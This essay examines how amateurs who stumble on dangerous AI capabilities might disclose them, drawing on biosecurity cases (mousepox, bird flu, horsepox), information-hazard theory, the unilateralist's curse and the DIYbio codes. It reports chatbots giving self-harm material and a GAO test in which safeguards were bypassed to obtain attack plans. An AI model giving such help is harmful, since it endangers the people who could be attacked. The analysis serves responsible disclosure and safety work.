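# Disclosure norms for amateurs who discover dangerous AI capabilities by accident

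## The choices open to someone who finds a dangerous AI capability by accident

People who use AI systems for ordinary purposes sometimes discover that a system will give help it should refuse. Disclosure norms are the customs and rules that guide whom they tell, what they hold back, and when, if ever, they publish. People in software security developed such norms over decades, and biology has its own. The norms in AI are newer and less settled, and they are least useful to people who have no employer, credentials or review board.

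In 2025, a man watching a television show asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, about something the show had mentioned, and the reply contained dangerous material about self-harm. He sent a tip to The Atlantic. Shroff (2025), in *ChatGPT Gave Instructions for Murder, Self-Mutilation, and Devil Worship*, reported that several of the magazine's staff then got similar replies. The man was an accidental discoverer, someone who comes upon a dangerous capability while doing something else. A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that would materially help a person cause serious harm.

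### A new capability, a failed safeguard or a mistake

The man had found a gap in an existing safeguard (training, filters or monitoring meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help). OpenAI's policy already forbade ChatGPT to encourage self-harm, and when Shroff asked for such material directly, the chatbot gave the details of a crisis hotline. The safeguard failed when the conversation reached the same material indirectly. Finds like this are the simplest to report, because the developer already agrees that the reply was wrong.

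It is harder to know what to do with a new capability, something that nobody, perhaps including the developer, knew the model could do. There may be no policy to cite and no safeguard to repair. Professional researchers had a similar experience when they trained models to write insecure computer code and then noticed that the models gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. "It was like a totally accidental finding," Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*. The team had found a new behaviour rather than a new skill, but they could show that it was real. On a selection of questions, the altered models gave plainly malicious answers 20% of the time, while the same base model without the extra training almost never did. An amateur with a single startling chat has no such comparison to rely on.

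Someone who thinks they have found a dangerous AI capability may be wrong. A chatbot's instructions can read like expert advice but not work, or they can repeat information available in any library.

People misjudge what is new even when the subject looks harmless. In April 2025, users of OpenAI's latest models noticed that ChatGPT could often name the place shown in a photograph. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos* describes how showing off this ability became a viral trend, and raises the worry that strangers could use it to track people down. Manual do Usuário's *ChatGPT can guess the location of photos* cites a finding by the news site TechCrunch that the new model did not do much better than an earlier one. The ability seemed new in good part because so many people had suddenly started looking at it.

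### What an amateur can and cannot do

An amateur here is someone acting without relevant credentials, an institution, a contract with the developer or a review board. Even a capable software engineer counts as an amateur if they stumble on a piece of dangerous biology.

The best recent evidence on how much skill it takes to get dangerous output comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, released in November 2026, describes a test from the spring of that year. Investigators took the four most used chatbots, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, and randomly assigned each to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. All four produced plans that GAO judged feasible, each in under 12 hours. The safeguards responded with refusals, deleted text or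 suspended accounts, but the investigators got past them with techniques already in common use. GAO had found failed safeguards on a known capability. It notes that none of the underlying information was new, though the chatbots put together within hours what would otherwise take weeks or months.

The investigators made only one attempt per platform, a small sample, and they were deliberately trying to break through. GAO also cautions that the time needed could vary with the user's experience. Still, all four attempts succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only specialists can extract such material. The man with the television show needed no technique, and GAO had already concluded in an earlier assessment, The Stack reported, that the usual techniques "do not require advanced programming knowledge or technical savvy".

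GAO brought in experts afterwards to help find out whether the plans would work. Its staff did research and surveillance and interviewed specialists. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that one was the bomb squad commander of a big-city fire department. An amateur has no such specialist to call, and without expert review often cannot tell a real danger from an error stated confidently.

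An amateur also lacks GAO's protection. GAO was doing a study that a senator had requested, whereas a private person who repeats a prompt to confirm a result may break the service's terms and lose the account that holds the evidence. GAO also interviewed officials at all four companies and printed their comments. An amateur usually knows no one at the company and writes to a general address, where the message is one of many and only its contents can show that it matters.

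### Information hazards

Sharing any such discovery can itself cause harm. *Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines an information hazard as a risk of harm that arises from spreading true information. It classifies these hazards partly by what is spread.

In a data hazard, the danger lies in specifics, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or the blueprint of a weapon. In an idea hazard, the general idea is enough, because a well-prepared person can work out the rest. Sometimes merely showing that something is possible makes others more likely to succeed at it. An attention hazard requires no new information. Someone who wants to do harm has a vast number of methods to choose from, and a public warning about one of them shortens the search, even if all the facts have been in print for years.

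With a chatbot, the prompt and the reply are data, and the claim that a particular model will competently help with a particular kind of attack is an idea. Redacting the prompt does not hide that idea. Getting from the idea to the data is also easier than in Bostrom's examples from nuclear physics. Someone who learns that fission can drive a bomb still needs a laboratory, but someone who learns that a named chatbot will help with a named task can open it and start trying. GAO seems to have considered this, since it never disclosed which platform had produced which plan.

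Secrecy can also backfire. Bostrom observed that when someone clumsily tries to suppress an idea, adversaries learn that it is worth having. His example was *Spycatcher*, by his account a rather dull book, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He also noted that some subjects attract cranks, so serious people avoid them for fear of looking like cranks themselves. An amateur who writes to a company about a catastrophic danger has to overcome that suspicion. Bostrom catalogued the harms of knowledge without weighing them against its benefits, so these points do not settle whether to publish.

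### Five options

The most cautious choice is to tell no one. Silence spreads no dangerous information, and it does no harm if the discoverer is mistaken. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat noticed that the fission of uranium released more neutrons than it took to start, which meant that an explosion of unprecedented power might be possible. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) recount in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that he vowed to keep this secret. When war broke out, he feared that the Germans were working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's own programme. Rotblat had assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, and they were. Silence does not stop others from making the same discovery, and it leaves the people who could prepare a defence unaware of the danger.

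In the personal post *The Responsible Disclosure Problem in AI Safety Research*, Laborde argues for silence, drawing on two years of experiments with jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer what its safeguards should refuse. Some of the results are publishable but dull. For others, Laborde can describe the general class of failure but not the method. The rest cannot be shown to anyone, though Laborde thinks they are the real argument for taking safety seriously. Since AI has no trusted intermediary to receive such findings, Laborde concludes that the responsible choice is to keep the finding private and bury the evidence. Burying the evidence goes too far, because securely stored evidence harms nobody and the discoverer needs it to help a developer who asks later.

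A private report to the developer informs the people who can retrain the model or adjust its filters, without telling the public. The outcome then depends on the developer's diligence. Laborde found that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, reserved its formal disclosure policy for cybersecurity flaws and took reports of jailbreaks at a separate email address, with no timetable and no safe harbor. A safe harbor is a promise not to sue, ban or report a researcher who acts in good faith within stated rules. Even a diligent developer may fix the reported flaw and leave similar ones open. In a separate publication, GAO cites the finding of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, and others that nobody can fully secure an AI system.

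Coordinated vulnerability disclosure adds a deadline. The discoverer first tells those who can fix the flaw, then publishes once it is fixed or an agreed delay, called the embargo, has passed. A coordinator, a third party such as the American centre CERT/CC, can pass the report to every affected company and set the date. The deadline gives the company a reason to hurry, and the public eventually learns of the problem. But the practice was developed for bugs that a vendor can patch. If the developer cannot remove a dangerous capability from the model, the embargo ends while the danger remains, and the discoverer must either drop the plan to publish or publish something that still works.

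GAO chose partial publication. It told the public that the four chatbots had produced usable plans but redacted the details. According to ABC News, it also shared its findings with the companies on request. This approach warns citizens and legislators while giving imitators less to work with, but readers must take the central claim on trust. They will probably trust a federal audit agency, but an amateur who withholds the evidence is hard to distinguish from someone who has found nothing. Laborde once presented such findings inside a multinational company and had to redact the talk so heavily that it barely made sense.

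Full publication removes the problem of trust because anyone can check the claim. Other developers can test their own models, and no company can let the matter drop quietly. Publication can also be a political act. In the late 1970s the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out and printed the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which apparently only four governments then possessed. They believed that secrecy left nuclear policy to a security elite without proper public scrutiny, and that breaking it was worth the help it might give to countries that wanted the weapon. Bostrom and colleagues think it is perhaps too soon to say whether the staff were wrong. The objection to full publication is that people who want to do harm can read it too, and nobody can take it back. The people who posted their photo-location results in 2025 chose full publication, probably without thinking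 of it as a choice.

Someone who has kept quiet about a finding can still report it, and someone who has reported it can still publish it, but neither step can be undone. This is a reason to start with the more private options, and it is stronger because other people may have the same finding.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose several people independently discover the same dangerous capability, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Even if they all want what is best for everyone, it will be published if any one of them wrongly concludes that publication is safe. Bostrom and colleagues named this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic person determines the outcome, so harmful acts happen too often. One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia, which many people could have carried out in the mid-nineteenth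 century. Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier, did so in 1859, expecting that a few rabbits could do little harm, and they went on to destroy large stretches of farmland.

The arithmetic is short. Let *p* be the probability that one holder wrongly judges release to be safe, and *n* the number of holders. One holder refrains with probability 1 − *p*. If their judgements are independent, all of them refrain with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that somebody releases is

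1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 20 people hold the capability and each independently has a 5% chance (*p*) of wrongly deciding to release it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With 14 holders, it already exceeds one half.

Bostrom and colleagues derive *p* from a simple model in which each person's estimate equals the true value of the act plus a random error, as likely to be too high as too low. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a single person wrongly judges the act worthwhile about 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four people goes ahead is about half. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The mistake happens because the highest estimate decides whether the act goes ahead, just as the bidder who most overrates the goods tends to win an auction.

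The formula only approximates how real discoverers behave. People who read the same forums tend to make the same mistakes, and when errors are correlated, the chance that at least one person errs is lower than the formula gives. But the model also leaves out people who want attention or money, which makes release more likely. The hardest number to estimate is *n*, the number of people who have the finding and could release it. An amateur cannot know *n*, but it is unlikely to stay at one if the chatbot is open to the public.

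The three philosophers propose a "principle of conformity" as a remedy, under which someone in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They describe three ways to do this.

People who have found the same capability can pool what they know and discuss what to do. This fails when they cannot identify one another, and it is awkward when the question is whether to share the information at all.

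They can also correct their own estimates without talking to anybody. They can ask how safe publication probably is given that everyone else with the finding has held back, just as a sensible bidder at an auction asks what the goods are probably worth given that everyone else bid less. In one worked example with two people, each should act only if the apparent benefit exceeds 0.54 standard deviations of the errors in their estimates; with four people, the threshold rises to 1. Its authors concede that few humans can do this calculation for a real case.

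Last, people can keep their own opinion but let the group decide what they do, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". They can follow existing laws and customs, or hold a vote. If a vote isn't possible, they can imagine one and act only if a majority would probably approve. The imagined vote suits an isolated amateur best because it requires no contact with anyone, but it works only for people who suspect they might be more optimistic than the rest of the group.

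Deference can suppress warnings. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem with the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them was wrong, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed an imagined vote among them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that lone actors who turned out right may be easier to remember than those who turned out wrong, and that the vote could include outsiders whom the decision affects. They also grant that the unilateralist's curse may have done good in the past by offsetting excessive respect for authority.

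*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes that last admission further. It argues that conformity, loyalty and the punishment of dissenters already hold people back, that a general duty to defer would hold them back more, and that those who want inaction should show the specific harm. One reader commented that many of those who chose not to leak the Pentagon Papers were implicated in what the papers revealed, so their reluctance was poor evidence about the common good. A developer deciding whether the public should hear of its own model's failure is in a similar position. Bostrom and colleagues also show that the curse can work in reverse. Where any one party can block an act, the most pessimistic judgement decides and the act happens too seldom. If a disclosure needed the consent of every affected company, the most reluctant company would decide whether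 it happened.

How much someone should defer to others depends on the safeguards between the act and its consequences. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but points out that institutions often make the correction already. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should still send it on to the next stage, because the later stages exist to catch such dangers. Armstrong argues that the curse matters where such protection is missing, as with small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated fields, and new technologies, and places future AI in all three categories. By the same reasoning, a private report resembles the molecule sent on for testing, because even if it is mistaken, someone with more knowledge examines it before anything irreversible happens. Twenty people who each report the same flaw privately do little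 worse than waste some time, whereas they run the 64% risk if each decides alone whether to post it.

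## Mousepox, bird flu and horsepox: how science has overseen dangerous findings

Biologists, unlike amateurs who make AI findings, have long had committees that review experiments before they begin and editors who review the results before publication. These reviewers worry most about dual-use research, which is done for a good purpose but could also help someone do harm. Disputes over mousepox, bird flu and horsepox between 2001 and 2018 tested how well this review works, and only the mousepox dispute, the earliest, began with an accidental discovery.

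### Mousepox

In the 1990s Ron Jackson and Ian Ramshaw, two scientists in Canberra, were trying to develop a contraceptive to control the mouse plagues that damage Australia's grain crops every few years. They planned to spread it with an altered form of mousepox, a virus that cannot harm people. *Designer Bugs* (Cohen, 2002) recounts that in January 1998 the altered virus killed all ten mice in a test, although mice of that strain normally survive the disease. By November the researchers knew that it also killed many vaccinated mice. Mousepox is closely related to smallpox, and vaccination is the main defence against smallpox, so they saw at once why the result might interest someone who wanted a weapon.

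The deaths in January were an accident, but Jackson and Ramshaw ran the November experiment deliberately. By then they knew they had made a virus deadlier, and they wanted to find out whether a vaccine would still work against it. The answer was useful to anyone planning a defence against smallpox, but it also made the finding much more dangerous to publish.

Reviewers had approved the project in advance. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, the proposal went to a biosafety committee at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and then to a government committee on genetic work. The researchers told both committees that the work might produce a virus lethal to the mice, though they thought this unlikely. By Jackson's account, neither committee raised any issue beyond routine containment, and nobody seems to have asked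 what a stranger might learn from the paper. The committees' job was to consider risks to people and the environment, and a virus that infects only mice poses few of those.

That question came up only after the results were in, and three years passed between the first deaths and publication. Jackson and Ramshaw consulted colleagues and two world authorities on smallpox, Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner, who recognized the implications but saw no reason to suppress the work. Nowak reported at the time in *Killer virus* that they also consulted the Australian Department of Defence before submitting the paper. The head of CSIRO approached the government, which did not object because it found no violation of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. This test was narrow because the treaty forbids making weapons, and research on a mouse contraceptive easily complies, whatever a reader might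 do with the results.

The paper appeared in the *Journal of Virology* in February 2001. Jackson told Nowak that the team wanted to warn the public that the technology existed, and other scientists that they could create something severe without much difficulty. Bob Seamark, who ran the research centre behind the project, gave a similar account in *Cutting edge* (Seamark, 2001). He described the policy as "total disclosure" and said the centre had expected to anger scientists and the public and to worry its sponsors. He thought the decision was right but said only time would tell.

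Some of the evidence since then supports him. CIDRAP's *Scientists research antidotes to super mousepox virus* (2003), from an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes how a team in St. Louis built on the Australian result by making its own vaccine-resistant mousepox, then found two combinations of treatments that protected mice. Within three years, the Australian publication had therefore led to both a defence and a second laboratory with the same kind of virus.

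*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), the most careful attempt to weigh such cases, reports that some critics saw nothing in the mousepox paper but danger to society. Another Australian group, from the same institution as one of the researchers, said that the result was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the work. There were also stories of scientists who had quietly thrown out their virus stocks after a similar surprise. If those stories are true, silence protected the public from some findings but left the next laboratory to stumble on them without warning. The Australian government gave much weight to that possibility when it judged publication to be safer.

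Defenders of the mousepox paper also pointed out that much of it was not new, and Jackson counted four earlier papers on related work. Lewis and colleagues show that publishing a result like this can still be risky, depending on who is likely to misuse it. If the likely misusers are a few highly skilled groups, they probably know the fact already or will work it out, so publishing it mainly helps people working on defences. If they are numerous and unskilled, publication can give them even an easy inference that most would never make alone. By this reasoning, Henderson and Fenner's advice was easier to defend in 2001, when few people could have used the result, than it would be once the necessary skills had spread. Lewis and colleagues set a higher bar for publishing the mousepox work than for other cases they studied, because the worst outcome, a smallpox that vaccines cannot stop, would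 threaten civilisation.

The researchers had little control over how the public learned of their work. Shortly before publication, Ramshaw mentioned the paper in a *New Scientist* interview on another subject, and the magazine prepared an article to coincide with the paper's release. Jackson thought the article was sensationalist. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that, after the uproar that followed, CSIRO refused further interviews and eventually ended the contraceptive project before it was complete. The two scientists lost their research programme even though they had consulted nearly everyone they could think of.

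### The bird flu papers

Ten years later the journals, rather than the authors, asked for outside advice. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by a different method. Natural H5N1 rarely passes from person to person but is often fatal. Lewis and colleagues cite 860 confirmed human cases between 2003 and 2018, 454 of them fatal. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes Fouchier calling his altered virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

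Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The editors asked for an opinion from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an American advisory committee with up to 25 voting members from fields that include microbiology, law enforcement and scientific publishing. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, there was no precedent for withholding the results of publicly funded research after submission.

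In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, its main reason was that the likely benefits, such as better vaccines and better monitoring of wild birds, did not justify the risk that someone would make a weapon. The journals could print the papers if the authors removed the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board's chair explained that people with a legitimate need to know should still have those details, and *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes a plan to give authorised researchers full access.

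In January 2012, while officials argued, the papers' lead authors and 37 colleagues agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* records that they extended the pause and ended it a year after announcing it. No law required the pause. It worked because few laboratories could do the experiments and their leaders all knew one another.

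The board's recommendation did not last as long. After a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. The US government then asked the board to look at revised manuscripts, which included more detail on how easily the viruses spread. On 30 March 2012 the board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to recommend the same for Fouchier's. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

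Part of the reason was that most members had come to think the work less dangerous than it first seemed. *One Study, Two Paths* also quotes Ken Berns, a geneticist on the board, who said that "they found out they couldn't make redaction work". Berns explained that there was no good international mechanism for getting the details to those who needed them, and no agency would take the job. That agency would have had to store the methods, decide which laboratories in which countries qualified, and answer for any leak. Bird flu crosses borders, so many people had a fair claim to the details, and each additional recipient would have made a leak more likely. Without a workable way to share the details selectively, the board had to choose between publishing everything and leaving out details that surveillance teams might need.

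The attempt at secrecy also came late. Fouchier had already told a conference that bird flu could be made transmissible between mammals, and months of public argument then spread the news further. Lewis and colleagues warn that public disputes of this kind can backfire, which is another example of Bostrom's attention hazard. They also point out that a pandemic could arise naturally. Publishing might help someone who wanted to cause a pandemic, but withholding the results might let a natural one develop unnoticed, because the people who monitor bird flu would not know which changes to look for.

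Redaction did go ahead in another case soon afterwards. In 2013 a team reported what it believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could neutralise, and the journal agreed to the researchers' request to withhold the genetic sequence. This was a responsible choice given what they knew, but it meant that few other groups could check the claim or work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that the toxin was less novel than reported and that an antitoxin did work. Trained specialists had overestimated a danger, and withholding the evidence made their mistake harder to correct. An amateur who is alarmed by a chatbot's reply but sends nobody the evidence also risks leaving a mistake uncorrected.

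### Horsepox

The horsepox dispute was about a project that went ahead as planned. David Evans and Ryan Noyce, virologists at the University of Alberta in Canada, recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox that specialists believed extinct. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a New York company, paid for the work as a possible step towards a new smallpox vaccine. The paper came out in *PLOS ONE* in January 2018.

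Several bodies had known about the project, but none had clear authority to stop publication on security grounds. Evans described the work to a World Health Organization committee on smallpox research in late 2016, after it was finished. *PLOS ONE* sent the manuscript to its committee on dual-use research, which judged that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks. American policy did not apply because the work was done at a Canadian university with a private company's money. A journal's review is also a weak barrier by itself, because authors can take a rejected paper to another journal. The most permissive editor then decides whether it is published, which is another case of the unilateralist's curse.

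Tom Inglesby, who directed the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, objected to both the experiment and the paper. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (Inglesby, 2018) argued that publication made it technically easier to recreate smallpox and that the claimed benefits did not justify this. He wanted a new norm of more openness and stronger oversight for experiments that raise the risk of a pandemic. In *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* (2018), Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar at George Mason University, judged the scientific case for a horsepox vaccine weak and the business case weaker. If he was right, the work offered little benefit to justify even a small risk.

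*Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (Noyce and Evans, 2018) accepted that the horsepox study was dual-use research of concern and that its methods could apply to smallpox, but argued that the danger already existed. Smallpox officially survives in two guarded collections, one in Russia and one in the United States, and synthetic biology has weakened the protection that guarding them provides. Scientists had already rebuilt the much smaller poliovirus. On this view, the horsepox study gave health agencies information they needed. *Synthetic viruses* (Thiel, 2018) agreed that the study did not much change the chance of smallpox returning, although Volker Thiel had been the study's academic editor and was defending a decision he had taken part in.

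Lewis and colleagues offer a way to test this reply. They compare a dangerous project to a puzzle and suggest that the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous one to publish. In Thiel's view, the horsepox paper contained no such piece. But Noyce and Evans described their virus as the largest anyone had assembled, and as a sign that probably any virus could be made. Bostrom noted that such a demonstration can help imitators even if every technique in it is familiar. Noyce and Evans's claim that the result was important enough to alert governments is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was of little use to anyone else. Both could be true if officials had been slower than potential attackers to see what was possible, but the public evidence does not show that they were.

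Even specialists who know each other's work disagreed. In *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018) stressed how hard it is to forecast a particular discovery's consequences. Gronvall also co-wrote the paper by Lewis and colleagues, which lists horsepox among the cases that suggest existing arrangements sometimes fail. Lewis and colleagues would rather the decision were made before the experiment, when a committee can still change the plan, than at the journal, when the researchers have finished and want the career credit that comes with publication.

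### American policy since 2012

The United States has tried to move the decision earlier. In March 2012, the month the advisory board reversed itself, the government issued a policy requiring federal agencies to review the dual-use research they funded. A 2014 policy extended this duty to the institutions doing the research. According to Lewis and colleagues, the rules applied only to projects that involved both one of seven types of experiment and an organism on a short list. The list included H5N1 but not mousepox or horsepox, so the rules would not have covered two of the three disputes in this section even if the research had been federally funded.

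Broader agreement came slowly. *H5N1* (Ehrlich, 2014), by a retired Arizona judge, found that there was still no consensus on how to oversee such research. Guidance issued in 2017 added a pre-funding review of projects likely to make potential pandemic pathogens more dangerous. In 2024 the government combined these policies into one, which was due to take effect in May 2025. That same month President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy. Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties, such as spreading more easily.

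The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came fourteen months later and is dated 20 July. It supersedes the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, and bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. In the National Institutes of Health's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called this the first explicit prohibition of its kind. The policy also replaces the list of organisms with a judgement about risk. Research counts as dangerous if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. That harm can be an information hazard. Including research that "achieves" an outcome means the definition covers accidents like the one in Canberra. The outcomes include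 weakening a vaccine's protection and recreating an extinct agent, so the definition now fits both mousepox and horsepox.

The binding rules apply to scientists who receive or apply for federal life-science funds, institutions that receive such funds, and the federal agencies that provide them. An institution that receives these funds must examine all its life-science research, including privately funded projects, and report the risky projects to its main federal funder each year. The rules don't cover institutions without federal funds, but the government strongly encourages them to adopt similar oversight and warns that failure to do so may count against them if they later seek a grant or contract.

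A self-funded person working alone therefore falls outside the policy, and the threat of losing future grants does little to deter someone who never intended to apply for one. The government acknowledges this gap in a footnote, saying that stopping all such research would take new legislation and that a working group will explore further measures, including for private funding. Other laws, such as controls on holding certain pathogens and on exports, still apply to individuals.

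Someone who gets dangerous biological advice from a chatbot is outside the policy for another reason. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless a foreign country, institution or person "of concern" is involved. It covers a grant proposal to make a dangerous organism designed on a computer, but not the design work alone. The White House science office will instead convene a group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) presents this as an alternative to cutting off funds for biological research that uses AI.

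By early December 2026, only some of the new system's deadlines had passed. The policy gave agencies until 18 October to set up an independent board to review borderline proposals, and until 17 November to issue guidance. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to form their own review bodies, each with at least five expert members. The suspension under the executive order continues until the guidance and the review system exist. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The society would prefer the government to invest in safer facilities and training.

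### What an amateur can borrow

The 2026 policy requires scientists who realise at any point that their work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research to stop at once and tell their institution and funding agency within 24 hours. This is the most useful part of the policy for an accidental discoverer. Jackson and Ramshaw had about ten months between the first dead mice and the result in vaccinated mice. A rule like this would have given other people a say in whether to do the second experiment.

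Someone who gets an alarming reply from a chatbot reaches a similar point very quickly, and may be tempted to keep asking to see how much more it will reveal. Nobody planned the accident, so it could not have been reviewed in advance, but anything done after it can be. The discoverer can save the conversation, stop, and tell someone before trying variations. The developer can run further tests on its own model and have specialists judge the answers, so the amateur usually has little reason to collect more dangerous material.

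Review before publication also works for amateurs' AI discoveries, provided reviewers are asked the right questions. The committees in Canberra considered whether the experiment was safe to carry out, and the Australian government considered whether it broke a treaty. Lewis and colleagues would instead ask how much the information adds to what is already widely available, whom it would help, and whether it could be released in a way that helps defenders more than attackers. An amateur can ask a knowledgeable person these questions without sharing the dangerous text, at least at first.

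Selective sharing may work better for AI than it did for bird flu. Health laboratories worldwide had a claim to the H5N1 details, and nobody would take charge of distributing them. If a finding concerns one company's chatbot, that company is the main party that needs the details, and it can change the model. This advantage disappears when the same problem affects many developers, or a model that anyone can download. Someone then has to decide who receives the details, and the amateur is as poorly placed to do that as the agencies that declined in 2012.

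Biology's means of enforcement do not carry over to amateurs. American oversight of biology depends on grants, and the heaviest penalties in the new policy are the loss of current funding and up to five years without more. An amateur has no grant to lose, and does not need an editor's approval to post a finding on social media. Nothing would require an amateur to wait for months, as the bird flu researchers did, while a board, two journals and several governments made their decisions.

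The institution is harder to replace. A university has to set up a review body of experts and exclude anyone with a conflict of interest. For an amateur, the obvious expert reviewer is the developer, which knows the model best but may suffer if the public learns about the flaw. That conflict matters little in confirming the flaw and working out how to fix it, but an amateur deciding whether to publish needs advice from someone who understands the danger and does not work for the company.

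## The DIYbio codes of 2011 and safety advice for amateur biologists

Do-it-yourself biology, or DIYbio, is biology that people do outside universities and companies, in garages, kitchens and shared community laboratories. Some practitioners are beginners who extract DNA from strawberries, and others are trained scientists with their own projects. They do this work without an employer, a grant or a review board, much like the amateurs who come upon dangerous AI capabilities. Since 2008 they have tried to build substitutes for the committees and safety officers that professional biologists have.

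### Two meetings and two codes

Jason Bobe and Mackenzie Cowell started the network DIYbio.org after about 25 people met in a pub in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in May 2008 to ask whether molecular biology could be a hobby. According to the network's own history, *About DIYbio.org*, iGEM, an international genetic engineering contest for students, excluded amateur teams in April 2009 over safety liability. *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* (Mehlman, Conlon and Pearlman, 2023) describes FBI raids on basement laboratories in 2004 and 2008 on suspicion that they held dangerous chemicals. In 2010 a presidential commission on bioethics expressed concern that amateurs were doing research without the norms that institutions provide.

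Bobe and Todd Kuiken of the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, convened the meetings that produced the codes. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear DIY Biologists' Use of Cutting-Edge Gene-Editing Technology?* (2016), Kuiken explained that the groups needed common principles before they took on more sophisticated projects, and that rules would work only if the groups wrote them together. According to the Wilson Center, the hobbyists also had a more defensive motive, which was to prove that they had ethical oversight while others debated whether the hobby was a security threat.

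Delegates from five European countries met at the London School of Economics in May 2011, and six North American groups met in San Francisco that July. According to *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio*, the organisers had wanted a single global code, but the participants at each meeting wrote their own. *DIYbio Code of Ethics*, a page on the DIYbio network's site, reproduces both codes. Each is a short list of headings with a line of explanation.

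Both codes include five principles: open access to biotechnology, transparency, public education, safety and peaceful purposes. The North Americans added respect for the environment, and tinkering, which they valued because it leads to insight and then to innovation. The Europeans added modesty, community, respect for living things, responsibility and accountability. The North Americans put open access first, while the Europeans began with transparency and safety. Biotechnology "should" serve only peaceful purposes in the North American code and "must" do so in the European one. The North American code reads partly as a case for the hobby, while the European code has more about how its members should treat other people.

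### A dangerous result under the codes

Neither code has a rule for a member of a community laboratory who gets an alarming result by accident, as the mousepox researchers did. The principle of peaceful purposes covers only the member's intentions, and the mousepox work would have met it. The safety principle is just "Adopt safe practices", which is sensible advice about handling the organism but doesn't help the member decide whom to tell.

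Transparency is the only principle in the codes that bears directly on publication, and it favours publishing. Both codes encourage members to share ideas, knowledge and data, and the European code also includes results. Neither code makes an exception for information hazards.

Openness had a safety purpose. In *Seven Myths & Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology*, Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet (2013) argue that working in the open lets others notice unethical behaviour and object. This is a good argument about conduct, because someone who sees a colleague handling bacteria carelessly can step in before anyone gets hurt. It fails when the information itself is dangerous, because by the time anyone objects to a post, others have already read it.

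The European principle of modesty, "Know you don't know everything", helps more. It gives a member reason to doubt both conclusions an amateur might jump to, that a result is harmless and that it is a catastrophe. Like the remedies for the unilateralist's curse, it makes people who take it seriously slower to act on their own estimates. But a member who doubts their own judgment still needs somebody to consult, and the code doesn't name anyone. The principle of community requires members to listen to concerns and answer them honestly, which assumes that other people already know enough to be concerned. The principle of accountability has a similar gap, because the code doesn't specify to whom members are accountable.

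### The question service

DIYbio.org began to fill this gap in January 2013 with a free service called Ask a Biosafety Expert. The Wilson Center paid for it, with additional support from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. *How It Works* explains that amateurs submitted questions online to a committee of volunteer professionals. Some members answered a selection of the questions, and the service published their answers. The volunteers included university biosafety officers, who would have advised these amateurs if they had worked at a university.

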